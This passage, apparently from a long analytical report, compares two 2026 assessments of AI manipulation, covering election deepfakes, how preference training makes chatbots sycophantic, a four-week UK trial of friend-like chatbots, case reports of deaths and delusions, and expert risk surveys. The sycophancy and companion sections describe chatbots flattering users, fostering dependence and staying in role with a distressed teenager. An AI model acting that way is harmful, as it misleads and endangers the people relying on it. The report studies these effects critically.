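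The fact-checking charity Full Fact worked with the University of Westminster on a more recent collection, *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*. It covers 112 AI-made or AI-altered items, including chatbots' false statements. People in the UK saw these items tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The analysts judged that 94 of them created a substantially false impression. Using a harm-risk model, they rated 46 items (41%) as having substantive potential to lead to consequences ranging from vigilante violence to financial loss, and 66 (59%) as having little or none.

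These ratings are judgements about potential harm and don't measure what happened to people who saw the items. Full Fact also says that more people in the UK now see AI-generated falsehoods than ever. That is quite likely, but a snapshot of 112 examples can't show it.

| Collection | Period | What it includes | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | 2024 US election | AI in political communications | 71 |
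| Purdue University | From 2017 to early 2025 | Political AI content, including posts by ordinary users | Just under 500 |
| Full Fact | January 2025 to March 2026 | AI misinformation seen in the UK | 112 |

The totals depend mostly on how each team searched and what it chose to include. Brennen and colleagues say that even the Purdue collection is far from representative of the AI-generated political content online. They conclude that there is too little data to say whether AI upended the 2024 election or hardly mattered.

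### The UN Panel's election cases

The UN Panel sets out its evidence on elections in a one-page box. It begins with a list, compiled by the security company Recorded Future, of 82 deepfakes of public figures found in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, or about two per country. Thirty of those countries held elections in that period or had them planned for 2024.

Many of the 82 deepfakes had little to do with winning votes. Recorded Future classified about 27% as scams, the most common purpose, in which a fake politician might recommend an investment. Only about 16% were for electioneering, although another quarter made someone appear to say things they hadn't said, which could also affect a campaign. The list shows that people in many countries made deepfakes of politicians and other public figures around election time, but it doesn't measure how many voters believed them.

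The Panel then describes three cases without naming the people involved.

**New Hampshire, January 2024.** Two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that used AI to imitate Joe Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the call, and the magician who made the recording told NBC News that it took under 20 minutes and earned him $150. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025.

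There is no sign that the call affected the result, though it may have kept some people at home. Biden wasn't on the ballot but won easily with write-in votes.

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Šimečka and the journalist said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The recording was harder to rebut because it appeared during the legal silence before the vote, when the media and politicians were supposed to stop campaigning. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer, and some commentators called the election the first to be swung by a deepfake.

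The recording is unlikely to have decided the Slovak election, though the vote margin doesn't rule it out. Smer won about 23% of the vote and Progressive Slovakia about 18%, so the recording would have had to move about 2.5% of all voters from one party to the other to reverse their order. If a fifth of voters heard it, one in eight of those listeners would have had to switch. That is a lot for one audio clip, since whole conversations with a persuasive AI moved American participants by only 2–3 points on a 100-point scale in experiments by Lin and colleagues. A smaller shift could still have affected which parties could form a coalition. *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024), which Bengio and colleagues cite, examines the case and questions the idea that the recording decided the election.

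In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a campaign that relied heavily on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote in December. Its ruling referred to undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence. This is the one case with an undeniable consequence, because the election had to start again.

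AI's part in it is much less clear. The UN Panel's main evidence is a test by the campaign group Global Witness, in which TikTok reportedly showed test accounts content supporting one candidate several times more often than content supporting a rival. TikTok disputed the findings. They concern a recommendation algorithm, which counts as AI under the Panel's broad definition but isn't a chatbot or an image generator. Such an algorithm can also promote videos that people made without AI.

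The annulment doesn't show how many votes the campaign changed either. The judges had to decide whether the election was fair, and an election can be unfair even if the same candidate would have won without the violations. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts shouldn't annul an election based solely on classified intelligence. The UN Panel notes that the ruling is still in legal dispute and that platform amplification was only one of several contested factors.

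The Panel also calls the annulment the first such decision in European history, but that is true only of annulments for digital interference. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential run-off in 2016 over the handling of postal votes.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

In some later cases, the campaigns themselves used AI more openly. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes two from the 2025 American elections. In Virginia, John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor, debated an AI-generated version of the Democrat Ghazala Hashmi after she declined all his requests for a debate. In New York, the former governor Andrew Cuomo posted a deepfake advertisement attacking his main opponent for mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and soon deleted it.

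Reid and Cuomo both lost, but they might have lost by more without the AI material, so their defeats don't show that it was useless. The two cases also differ in kind. Viewers who knew about Reid's stunt would know they weren't watching the real Hashmi, so it was closer to satire than to covert manipulation, although an invented opponent can still misrepresent the real one's views.

A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake television news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Like the New Hampshire call, it could have kept supporters at home without changing anyone's opinion. Connolly denounced it and won with about 63% of the vote. A fake of the same quality would be more worrying in a close race, especially if it appeared too late for the candidate to respond.

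Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe in 2024 as a sign of stability. The way people use AI has changed since then. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, noted in August that millions of people now use chatbots both to find and to create election information. The collections described above consist mostly of public material, and a researcher who searches advertisements and social media posts won't see a wrong polling date that a chatbot gives one voter in a private conversation.

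Companies can choose to reduce that risk. According to Clegg, before the 2024 election Meta required its own chatbot to answer questions about when and how to vote with links to authoritative sources. On election day, the chatbot also had to direct people who asked about the results to such sources until several news organisations had projected a winner.

### "Heavily influenced" or "not yet widespread"

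The UN Panel's claim that deepfakes targeting candidates have "heavily influenced" elections rests on one essay, *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections*, from the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute. The essay doesn't support the claim, since it states that "no direct, quantifiable impact on election outcomes has been identified". Its subtitle says that AI didn't disrupt the 2024 election, but that its effects will probably be greater in future.

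The Brennan Center describes many attempts to influence elections with deepfakes. Deepfakes of celebrities criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi went viral during India's 2024 election, and a former American deputy sheriff living in Russia helped make fabricated videos, including one that falsely accused the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz of assault. Some of this material circulates in encrypted apps such as WhatsApp, where outsiders can see very little. These examples support only the claim that people have repeatedly *targeted* elections with deepfakes.

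The Panel's case box, 15 pages after the sentence about "heavily influenced" elections, is more careful. In it, the members acknowledge the dispute among experts and write only that the cases "may point to a recurring pattern". Readers who see only the earlier sentence will get a much stronger impression than those who read the box.

The annulment of Romania's whole election is weak evidence for the stronger wording, because the Panel's sentence is about deepfakes that target candidates. The Romanian dispute was mainly about the promotion of a candidate by coordinated accounts, undeclared money and TikTok's algorithm.

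Bengio and colleagues find "limited systematic evidence" that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world or effective compared with human-made content. That wording matches their sources, including the commentary by Brennen and colleagues. But their heading and summary describe real-world use as "documented but not yet widespread", which goes a little further than their evidence. The phrase suggests that researchers looked properly and found little, but the limited evidence leaves open whether they missed most of it.

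Brennen and colleagues warn that declaring AI had no real effect on the 2024 election is just as rash as predicting a disaster beforehand.

The Safety Report 2026 is more reliable than the UN Panel report on whether AI has changed election results, though both overstate what is known. The Safety Report's paragraph describes the evidence correctly, but the heading above it is slightly too confident. The UN Panel report claims heavy influence, but the only source it cites contradicts that claim.

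The Panel's broader concern about public trust is harder to judge from these cases. The Brennan Center argues in an essay that deepfakes damage trust even if no single fake decides an election. But it gives no measurements of the damage, and people had many reasons to distrust politicians before deepfakes existed.

### What would show an effect

To show that AI content changed an election result, a researcher would need to know who saw it and how those people would have voted otherwise. The difference in votes would have to be larger than the winning margin. A fake's view count is only a rough indication of who saw it, because one person may watch a video several times and many viewers may be abroad or too young to vote. It does not show how viewers would have voted otherwise.

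A researcher could estimate how the New Hampshire call affected turnout, because American states record who voted, though not how they voted. The researcher would need the list of phone numbers that Kramer's contractors dialled, and could match it to those records to compare turnout among recipients with turnout among similar people who didn't get the call. Suppose 38% of the recipients voted, compared with 40% of the others. If the groups were otherwise alike, the call stopped about 2% of its recipients from voting, or 200 out of 10,000. The comparison would be most convincing if the contractors had picked the numbers at random.

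Social media campaigns are harder to study, because platforms show political content to people likely to be interested in it. Someone who sees a fake video of a candidate may have disliked the candidate already, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would exaggerate its effect. A better test would use accidents of timing. For example, if a platform removed a video in one region several hours earlier than in another, researchers could compare how opinions changed in the two places. They would need the platform's records, and Brennen and colleagues report that companies have cut back researchers' access to data in recent years.

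Even a proven effect on votes wouldn't show that AI made the difference. Actors, photo editors and human propagandists produced fakes before AI, so a researcher would also have to estimate what the campaign could have done without it. Wack and colleagues took a partial step by comparing one site before and after it adopted AI, but their comparison covers the site's output, not votes.

Brennen and colleagues propose, as a modest first step, that Google and Meta add a yes-or-no field for AI use in political advertisements to the data that researchers download. Both companies already collect and label this information. With the new field, researchers could count the labelled advertisements in minutes, but they would still miss covert operations, whose operators have no reason to disclose their use of AI.

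## Trials and case reports on flattering and companion chatbots

Covert campaigns are deliberate, but a chatbot can also mislead a user without anyone intending it. Both 2026 reports count such cases, now that they cover influence on individuals as well as public opinion. The harm doesn't depend on the intention. Someone who stops taking a medicine because a chatbot agreed they didn't need it is equally at risk whether a criminal wrote the chatbot's instructions or the agreement was a side effect of training.

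### How training produces flattery

Sycophancy comes largely from post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. A common method has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices and express them as scores.
4. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

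People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so agreeable answers score higher and the chatbot learns to give more of them.

Even a mild preference for flattery can have a large effect on a model. If people choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time, a standard reward model scores the flattering answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.41/β), where β is a setting that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, a model that used to flatter half the time will flatter about 98% of the time. Real training rarely goes that far, and developers can tell raters to mark flattery down, but training on such preferences still pushes the model towards flattery.

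The UN Panel writes that chatbots developed sycophancy "to prolong interactions and create emotional attachment". The four steps don't require that purpose, because they produce sycophancy even if raters only slightly prefer answers that agree with them. A company that also trains its chatbot to keep people talking would further encourage sycophancy.

Friendlier models seem to be more sycophantic. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made one model more or less friendly and tested each version for sycophancy. The average score rose from 36.9% for the least friendly version to 88.6% for the most friendly. Bengio and colleagues describe a separate study in which training models to sound warm made them 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing false beliefs or giving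 unsafe medical advice. The warm models did about as well as the others on standard benchmarks, so a developer who relied on benchmarks could miss the problem.

### The four-week trial

Kirk and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, also ran the best available trial of how such chatbots affect people over time. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, nearly all of whom then talked to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks between April and June 2025. The researchers randomly varied how friendly each person's chatbot was, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether the person discussed emotional subjects or UK policy with it.

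The researchers varied the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotions and claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. Written instructions would have been simpler, but participants could have undone them by asking the chatbot to behave differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, models with written instructions drifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, and the steered model drifted by less than a quarter of a point.

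The table compares the two friend-like versions with the two tool-like ones. All the measures are on 100-point scales.

| Measure | Friend-like minus tool-like |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Participant felt understood | +10.3 |
| Participant felt sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Participant expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
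| Participant saw the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |

In the first conversation, the friend-like versions were 11 points more engaging than the tool-like ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because participants had tired slightly of the friend-like versions and warmed to the tool-like ones. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with the friendlier versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less.

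The comparison is a bit strong for changes of this size. The friend-like versions became only about 3 points less engaging over the month. The trial measured sadness with a single question, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Psychologists usually look for four signs of attachment. Harvard D3, a research institute, lists them as staying close, distress at separation, seeking comfort, and drawing enough security from the relationship to act independently. The trial's main measure covers only distress at separation.

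At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had just one session, and about 28% of them said goodbye, calculated from the odds ratio of 2.02 between the two groups.

The 16-percentage-point gap is consistent with attachment growing with use, but people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Overall, participants also didn't say goodbye significantly more often to friend-like versions than to tool-like ones. Some probably said goodbye just to be polite.

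About 23% of the daily users came to like the chatbot less while feeling sadder at the end of each week. Kirk and colleagues report that one more person fell into this group for every 11 who discussed emotional subjects with a friend-like chatbot rather than politics with a tool-like one. They call the pattern a signal of "dependency formation". But they sorted people only by whether each trend went up or down, so someone whose liking barely fell could still count.

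When training chatbots, developers usually collect ratings of single conversations, where friend-like chatbots have their biggest advantage. In the trial, a company that relied on first-day ratings would have overestimated that advantage almost threefold compared with ratings after a month. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more friend-like. The typical 2025 model was about halfway between the unmodified Llama and the version that produced the most attachment.

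### How many people use chatbots for company

The Institute surveyed emotional use of AI through the questionnaire that the trial's 2,028 participants filled in before starting. Other figures come from a smaller British survey published by the Bennett School at Cambridge (2025), the Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025), and Axios's *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026).

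| Date | Who | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 2,028 UK adults | In the previous 12 months, 33% had turned to AI for company, socialising or emotional support (8% weekly and 4% daily) | Kirk and colleagues |
| October 2025 | 750 people in the UK | Nearly 1 in 20 relied on AI for emotional support | Bennett School |
| December 2025 | Users of English-language companion apps worldwide | Over 16 million a day and 68 million a month | Autonomy Institute |
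| December 2025 | People aged 18–24 in the UK | Four in five had interacted with an AI companion | Autonomy Institute |
| May 2026 | People aged 25–34 | Under 10% felt an emotional bond with an AI system, the highest share of any age group | Axios |
| July 2026 | US adults | Chatbots reached at least 24% for therapy and companionship | UN Panel |

The figures vary so much mainly because the questions differ. Many people have tried an AI companion, far fewer rely on one, and fewer still feel attached to one. In the Institute's survey, 68% of those who had used AI this way used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and only 5% used products made for companionship, so counts of companion apps miss most of this use.

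Estimates of how common companion use is also depend on how it is measured. The House of Lords Library cites a study that ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI in 2025, while Axios reports that the companies behind the main chatbots say companion-like use is rare. According to OpenAI figures that Bengio and colleagues cite, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. With 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people.

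Even regular users of companion apps often use them moderately. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a survey of 404 regular users, in which 15% logged on every day, more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour, and only 12% said they used the apps to cope with loneliness. The number of users is probably still growing, since the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reported in July that AI users were increasingly turning to it for personal support.

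### Whether companions relieve loneliness

The UN Panel reports that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as human company can. This is plausible, since a chatbot is available at any hour, doesn't judge, and can lift someone's mood. However, the Panel's references for the claim, which include *Cruel companionship*, are mostly reviews and critical essays.

The results for longer use are less encouraging. In the four-week trial, friend-like chatbots improved people's mood just after a conversation by 2.5 points more than tool-like ones did, but the benefit shrank over the month. The friendliness had no detectable effect on social health, which included loneliness. The estimated effect was 0.04 standard deviations (margin of error −0.02 to 0.10), so the trial rules out all but a very small benefit.

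The trial can't rule out a benefit from having a chatbot at all, because everyone in it had one. The closest comparison is with people who talked to a chatbot only once. After a month, people who had discussed their feelings every day had about the same emotional health as this group, while those who had discussed politics were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional chats may take time away from more useful activities. Participants were not randomly assigned between the studies, so this explanation is tentative.

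Heavy users of chatbots are often lonelier, a correlation the MIT Media Lab found in a trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users. Chatbots may crowd out friends, lonely people may use chatbots more, or both. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which existing vulnerabilities led to heavier use.

The trial's participants were also a cross-section of British adults, most of whom presumably had other people to talk to. A housebound widower might benefit much more from a companion chatbot, or become much more dependent on it. The evidence is better for chatbots designed specifically for mental health care. Bengio and colleagues say these can bring small to moderate improvements in depression.

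### Deaths and delusions

The most serious reports concern people who died or lost touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots. The UN Panel covers them in a box headed "Fatalities linked to sycophancy". Its main case comes from Megan Garcia's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 about the death of her 14-year-old son. Garcia said a chatbot built to keep users engaged had drawn him into an intense, sexualised fantasy relationship. When he told it that he was in severe distress, it stayed in character and did not remind him that it wasn't human, suggest professional help or alert his guardians.

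The Panel also mentions lawsuits which allege that companion apps and chatbots contributed to self-harm and suicide among both minors and adults.

The clinical evidence it cites includes a paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* by Morrin and colleagues on how a person and a chatbot might build a delusion together, and a paper by Hudon and Stip on what some people call "AI psychosis". The term is a new label for a pattern that clinicians and journalists have described, not an established diagnosis.

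A case report can establish that something happened and, if the transcript survives, what the chatbot wrote and whether the safeguards failed. One well-documented failure proves that a product can fail in that way, and a company doesn't need a randomised trial to fix it.

A single case is much weaker evidence of causation than a trial, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot. Coincidences are also inevitable when so many people use the same product. Suppose one adult in 1,000 has a severe mental health crisis in a given month. Among 100 million adult chatbot users, 100,000 would have a crisis that month even if chatbots had no effect, and many would have talked to a chatbot shortly beforehand.

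Bengio and colleagues report that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. This figure shows how many vulnerable people ChatGPT reaches but not how many it has harmed.

A causal explanation is more convincing if the symptoms began after the heavy chatbot use did, if the delusion contains ideas that the chatbot introduced, and if the person improved after stopping. To estimate how often chatbots cause such harm, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use them. The chatbot companies hold most of the necessary records.

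Lawsuits don't fill this gap, because a complaint is one side's account and a settlement may end the case before anyone tests the evidence. Courts may also have to decide whether a company took reasonable care, which is a different question from how much chatbots raise the risk across all users.

Garcia's account doesn't fit neatly under sycophancy either. The Panel reasons that the chatbot effectively validated the boy's intentions, but much of what went wrong was that it stayed in role when it should have stopped, and a less flattering chatbot might have done the same.

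### The 9% figure

In a passage about people who use general-purpose AI for their mental health, the UN Panel also states that studies document harmful responses in "9% of interactions". The sentence has no reference. The nearest references are to Rousmaniere and colleagues' survey of how Americans use language models for mental health, a study of one mental health app, and a news report about a lawsuit.

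None of these is a good basis for a general rate. A survey can measure how many people remember a harmful response, which is very different from the share of interactions that were harmful. If 1,000 people each had 100 conversations and 90 of them each had one harmful conversation, 9% of the people would report harm, but 0.09% of the conversations would have been harmful. A study of a single app couldn't establish the rate for ChatGPT.

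Without a source, nobody can tell what the 9% figure measures or who judged the responses harmful, so policymakers shouldn't use the figure to estimate how many people chatbots harm.

### A systemic risk or a kind of manipulation

The UN Panel calls sycophancy "a systemic risk with documented consequences". Bengio and colleagues give no single verdict, because they discuss it partly as manipulation and partly as a threat to human autonomy. In discussing autonomy, they worry that biased answers make it harder for people to reach informed decisions. They also write that there is "no clear evidence" that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem.

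The Safety Report is more accurate than the Panel about the deaths and delusions. The Panel's box correctly calls the lawsuits' claims allegations, but its heading and summary make the link seem firmer. "Documented consequences" better describes milder effects. The Panel cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to be considerate towards others and promotes dependence.

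However, the Panel is right to call the risk systemic, because it comes from a training method that many companies share, and the same behavior reaches hundreds of millions of people at once. The Safety Report splits the subject between two sections, which makes this harder to see.

Sycophancy is arguably a form of manipulation. Users mostly don't know that a chatbot praises their business plan partly because earlier users liked praise, so they lack the "full awareness" in the Safety Report's definition. Training also selects answers for their effect on users, much as a con artist learns which lines work. The resulting flattery can bypass a person's judgement even if nobody intended it to.

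The case against classifying chatbot flattery as manipulation is that manipulation normally requires someone with a goal. If a developer wanted honest answers and got flattery, the chatbot is a faulty product, and calling the fault manipulation wrongly implies intent. The remedies also differ, because a company can ban a propagandist's account but has to retrain a sycophantic model. Some users also knowingly choose a warm chatbot.

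The objection is weaker once a company knows about the effect and keeps it because it is profitable. Scientific American reports that users of Replika, a popular companion app, can choose the kind of relationship they have with their companion, but have to pay for some options, such as partner or spouse. Charging for these options isn't manipulation in itself, because users know what they are buying. But it gives the company a reason to deepen their attachment. If the company tunes the companion to do that without telling them, the influence has a purpose and the company is responsible for it.

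## Surveys of experts and the public

When surveyed about which risks worry them most, experts and the public usually rank misinformation and disinformation at or near the top. This can be consistent with the Safety Report 2026, which describes AI manipulation as "documented but not yet widespread", because the surveys measure concern, often about false information of every kind, while the report assesses evidence about AI.

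### The World Economic Forum's rankings

The best-known survey comes from the World Economic Forum. Each year it asks people to "estimate the likely impact (severity)" of a list of global risks over two years and over ten. They score each risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranks the risks by average score.

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, misinformation and disinformation rose from 16th to first in the two-year ranking. They stayed first in the 2025 edition and fell to second in the 2026 edition. The table compares them with "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which the Forum first listed as a separate risk in 2024.

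| Edition | Survey dates | People who rated severity | Misinformation, 2 years | Misinformation, 10 years | AI outcomes, 2 years | AI outcomes, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 September to 9 October 2023 | 1,312 | 1st | 5th | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 2 September to 18 October 2024 | 780 | 1st | 5th | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 12 August to 22 September 2025 | 1,105 | 2nd | 4th | 30th | 5th |

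The list had 34 risks in the 2024 edition and 33 in the next two.

Misinformation fell to second place in 2026 as geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against rival countries) climbed eight places to first. Misinformation could have dropped a place with the same score as the year before, so the fall doesn't show that people became less worried about it.

The World Economic Forum also asks which risks are most likely to cause a global crisis in the coming year. For 2024, respondents could choose up to five of 20 risks, and 53% chose "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", which came second to extreme weather. For 2026, they could choose only one of 33. The misinformation category, no longer labelled "AI-generated", came fifth with 7%.

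Most of the drop from 53% to 7% comes from the new rules, not from a fall in concern. If people had chosen at random, misinformation would have got about 25% under the old rules and 3% under the new ones. In both years it got a little over twice its random share.

The low two-year rank of "adverse outcomes of AI" is harder to interpret. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either see these outcomes as fairly distant or count them as part of more immediate risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. If the second explanation is right, the two ranks can't be compared directly, because someone afraid of deepfakes may have counted that fear under misinformation rather than under AI. A year earlier, when AI outcomes ranked 31st, the World Economic Forum warned against complacency.

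AI outcomes also ranked eighth among the risks most likely to cause a crisis in 2026, but only 30th in severity over two years. The two ranks can differ because the Forum calculates them differently. About 4% of respondents, or roughly 50 people, chose AI as the most likely cause of a crisis, which was enough for eighth place because votes were spread over 33 risks. The severity rank is based on the average rating from all respondents. If 4 people in 100 rated AI at 7 and the other 96 rated it at 3.5, its average would be 3.64. It would then rank below a risk that everyone rated at 4, even if nobody chose that risk as the most likely cause of a crisis.

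### Who answers and what they rate

The respondents whom the World Economic Forum calls experts come from its own network, and most are probably not experts on misinformation. In the 2026 edition, 38% worked in business, 24% in academia and 10% in government. More than half lived in Europe or Northern America.

In spring 2025, a separate Forum survey asked over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to choose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. Misinformation came first in Czechia and third in Canada but missed the top five in Germany, where executives put the adverse outcomes of AI first. Neither risk made the top five in Brazil or India. Because answers varied so much between countries, a high global rank is a poor guide to what executives in a particular country consider most pressing.

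The World Economic Forum's definition of misinformation and disinformation is also much broader than AI, covering persistent false information, deliberate or not, that spreads widely through media networks. A lie on state television, a rumour about a vaccine and a doctored photograph all count, even if nobody used AI to make them. The Forum does connect the risk with AI in its commentary, and since the 2024 edition it has classed misinformation as a technological risk instead of a societal one. But respondents don't say how much of their score is due to AI.

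More importantly, the definition assumes that the false information succeeds in "shifting public opinion in a significant way towards distrust in facts and authority". Respondents who doubt that most false content persuades anybody are still supposed to rate how bad it would be if it did. The survey therefore assumes that false content persuades people, whereas the Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on whether AI-made content does so outside the laboratory.

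It is also unclear whether "likely impact" means the damage if the risk occurs or that damage weighted by its probability, so two respondents with identical beliefs could give very different scores. If a risk has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, one respondent might give it a 7 because the disaster would be terrible, and another might give it a 2 because it probably won't happen.

Respondents probably also give more weight to risks that are in the news. The survey behind the 2024 edition took place less than a year after ChatGPT's release and shortly before a year of elections in many countries, which may explain much of the jump from 16th to first. New technology and elections are both sensible reasons for concern, but a risk can rise in the ranking because of them without any new evidence of harm.

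### The UN advisory body's survey

A survey for the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which proposed what became the UN Panel, avoids one of these problems by asking only about harms from AI. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, describes answers from 348 experts in 68 countries, collected between 13 and 25 May 2024. The experts rated how concerned they were that harms in 14 areas would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months.

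Damage to information integrity came first. Three other areas are useful for comparison because two include forms of manipulation and the third came second.

| Harm from AI | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as misinformation and impersonation | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Use by companies in ways that harm customers, such as hyper-targeted advertising and addictive products | 61% |
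| Unintended autonomous actions, including deceptive or manipulative ones | 42% |

The experts were thus much more worried about fakes and falsehoods than about AI systems that manipulate people on their own initiative. They responded before most of the experiments and incidents described in earlier sections, and a similar group might answer differently now. The last category also includes loss of control over AI agents, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean respondents dismissed manipulation.

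Information integrity's overall first place also depended on Western respondents. The sample was split almost evenly between people from Western countries (a UN group that includes the United States, Australia, Israel and Türkiye) and everyone else. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Western group rated its concern about information integrity at 4.28 on average, clearly its highest score. The others rated it at 4.13, which put it third, behind military use by states (4.20) and inequality in who controls AI (4.14). These differences are small.

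The United Nations built its list of invitees from the networks of the advisory body and the Secretary-General's technology envoy, then added people through referrals, particularly from regions that are often less represented. The referrals improved the geographical spread, but the sample still wasn't random. People who take part in UN discussions of AI may be more concerned about its harms than other experts are. The advisers call the result a "snapshot" of perceptions.

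The experts rated how concerned they were that the harms would become much more serious, not how likely they thought this was. The 18-month period ended in November 2025, so the outcome can in principle be checked, but it wouldn't show whether the experts were right. Someone who is very concerned about a 20% chance of disaster hasn't made a mistake if the disaster doesn't happen. The survey would have been more useful to later assessments if the experts had given probabilities and the questions had specified how to measure the outcome.

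### AI researchers, misinformation researchers and the public

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Among those who answered, 86% thought that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 79% thought the same about AI manipulating large-scale trends in public opinion.

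These researchers understand the technology better than most of the Forum's respondents, so the high level of concern isn't only due to laypeople misunderstanding AI. But they aren't necessarily experts on how voters respond to propaganda. The 30-year period also lets respondents consider systems far more capable than today's, whereas the Safety Report's phrase "not yet widespread" describes the present.

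The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body that assesses threats to reliable information, surveys people who study the subject. In 2024 it surveyed about 400 of them, and nearly two-thirds expected the information environment to get worse, up from just over half in 2023. Respondents saw the owners of social media platforms as the biggest threat. A government guided by this result might address the power of the platforms before regulating chatbots, even though both fall under "misinformation" in a ranking like the Forum's.

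The public is worried too. The Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries in early 2025, and a median of 72% called the spread of false information online a major threat to their country, slightly more than said the same of terrorism or the global economy. Again, the question covered all false information, whether or not AI produced it.

None of these polls measures how often AI has manipulated respondents, who may not have noticed it or may blame AI for a genuine video they dislike. Polls are better at measuring trust, because people can say whether they still believe what they see online.

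### Setting priorities by concern or by evidence

The surveys are worth taking seriously mainly because governments have to divide their attention among risks now, while the evidence about those risks is uneven. A government that set priorities by evidence alone would tend to favour the risks that are easiest to measure, such as cyberattacks. Survey respondents who rate severity can allow for harms that nobody has measured yet. Widespread worry may also do harm, because people who expect fakes everywhere may stop believing true reports, even if fakes are rare.

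The case for relying on the Safety Report is that its claims are specific enough to act on and to correct. A good study could show that Bengio and colleagues are wrong about how widespread AI manipulation is, but no study could establish that misinformation should have ranked third instead of second. A government also can't tell from a rank what to do, because respondents who put misinformation second may blame chatbots, newspapers, foreign governments or the government itself, and each diagnosis calls for a different remedy.

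In January 2025, the Forum ranked misinformation first for the second year running, while Bengio's Safety Report 2025 found no scientific consensus on the likely impact of using AI to manipulate public opinion. Bengio was looking for evidence that manipulative content reaches people and changes what they believe and do, and public concern isn't evidence of that.

Concern at this level is a good reason to fund that research and better monitoring, which would cost fairly little if the worry turned out to be exaggerated. It is a much weaker reason to restrict what people may publish or what chatbots may discuss. A government needs evidence of how the content affects people to justify such restrictions.

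## Theories of how large the effects could become

Nobody has measured how much AI persuasion changes a whole society, so claims about how large its effects could become rest on theory. Researchers who accept the same laboratory results still disagree about the size of these effects, mostly because they disagree about whether and how persuasive messages change public life.

### From intent to impact

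Bengio writes in the Safety Report 2025 that people have to see, believe and act on a manipulator's content before it affects society, and there is little evidence about these stages. Bengio adds that some harms bypass these stages, such as a general loss of trust without any measurable change in what individuals believe.

Only a fraction of people remain after each stage, so the overall effect depends on multiplying these fractions. Suppose a country has 10 million voters, and an AI conversation raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points in the laboratory. The table shows what happens to that effect in two invented cases.

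| Stage | A campaign that has to find an audience | A chatbot that people already use |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 20% see an invitation to chat: 2,000,000 | 50% use the chatbot: 5,000,000 |
| Attention | 2% of them discuss the policy: 40,000 | 40% of them discuss the policy: 2,000,000 |
| Effect | 10% of them change their minds: 4,000 | 10% of them change their minds: 200,000 |
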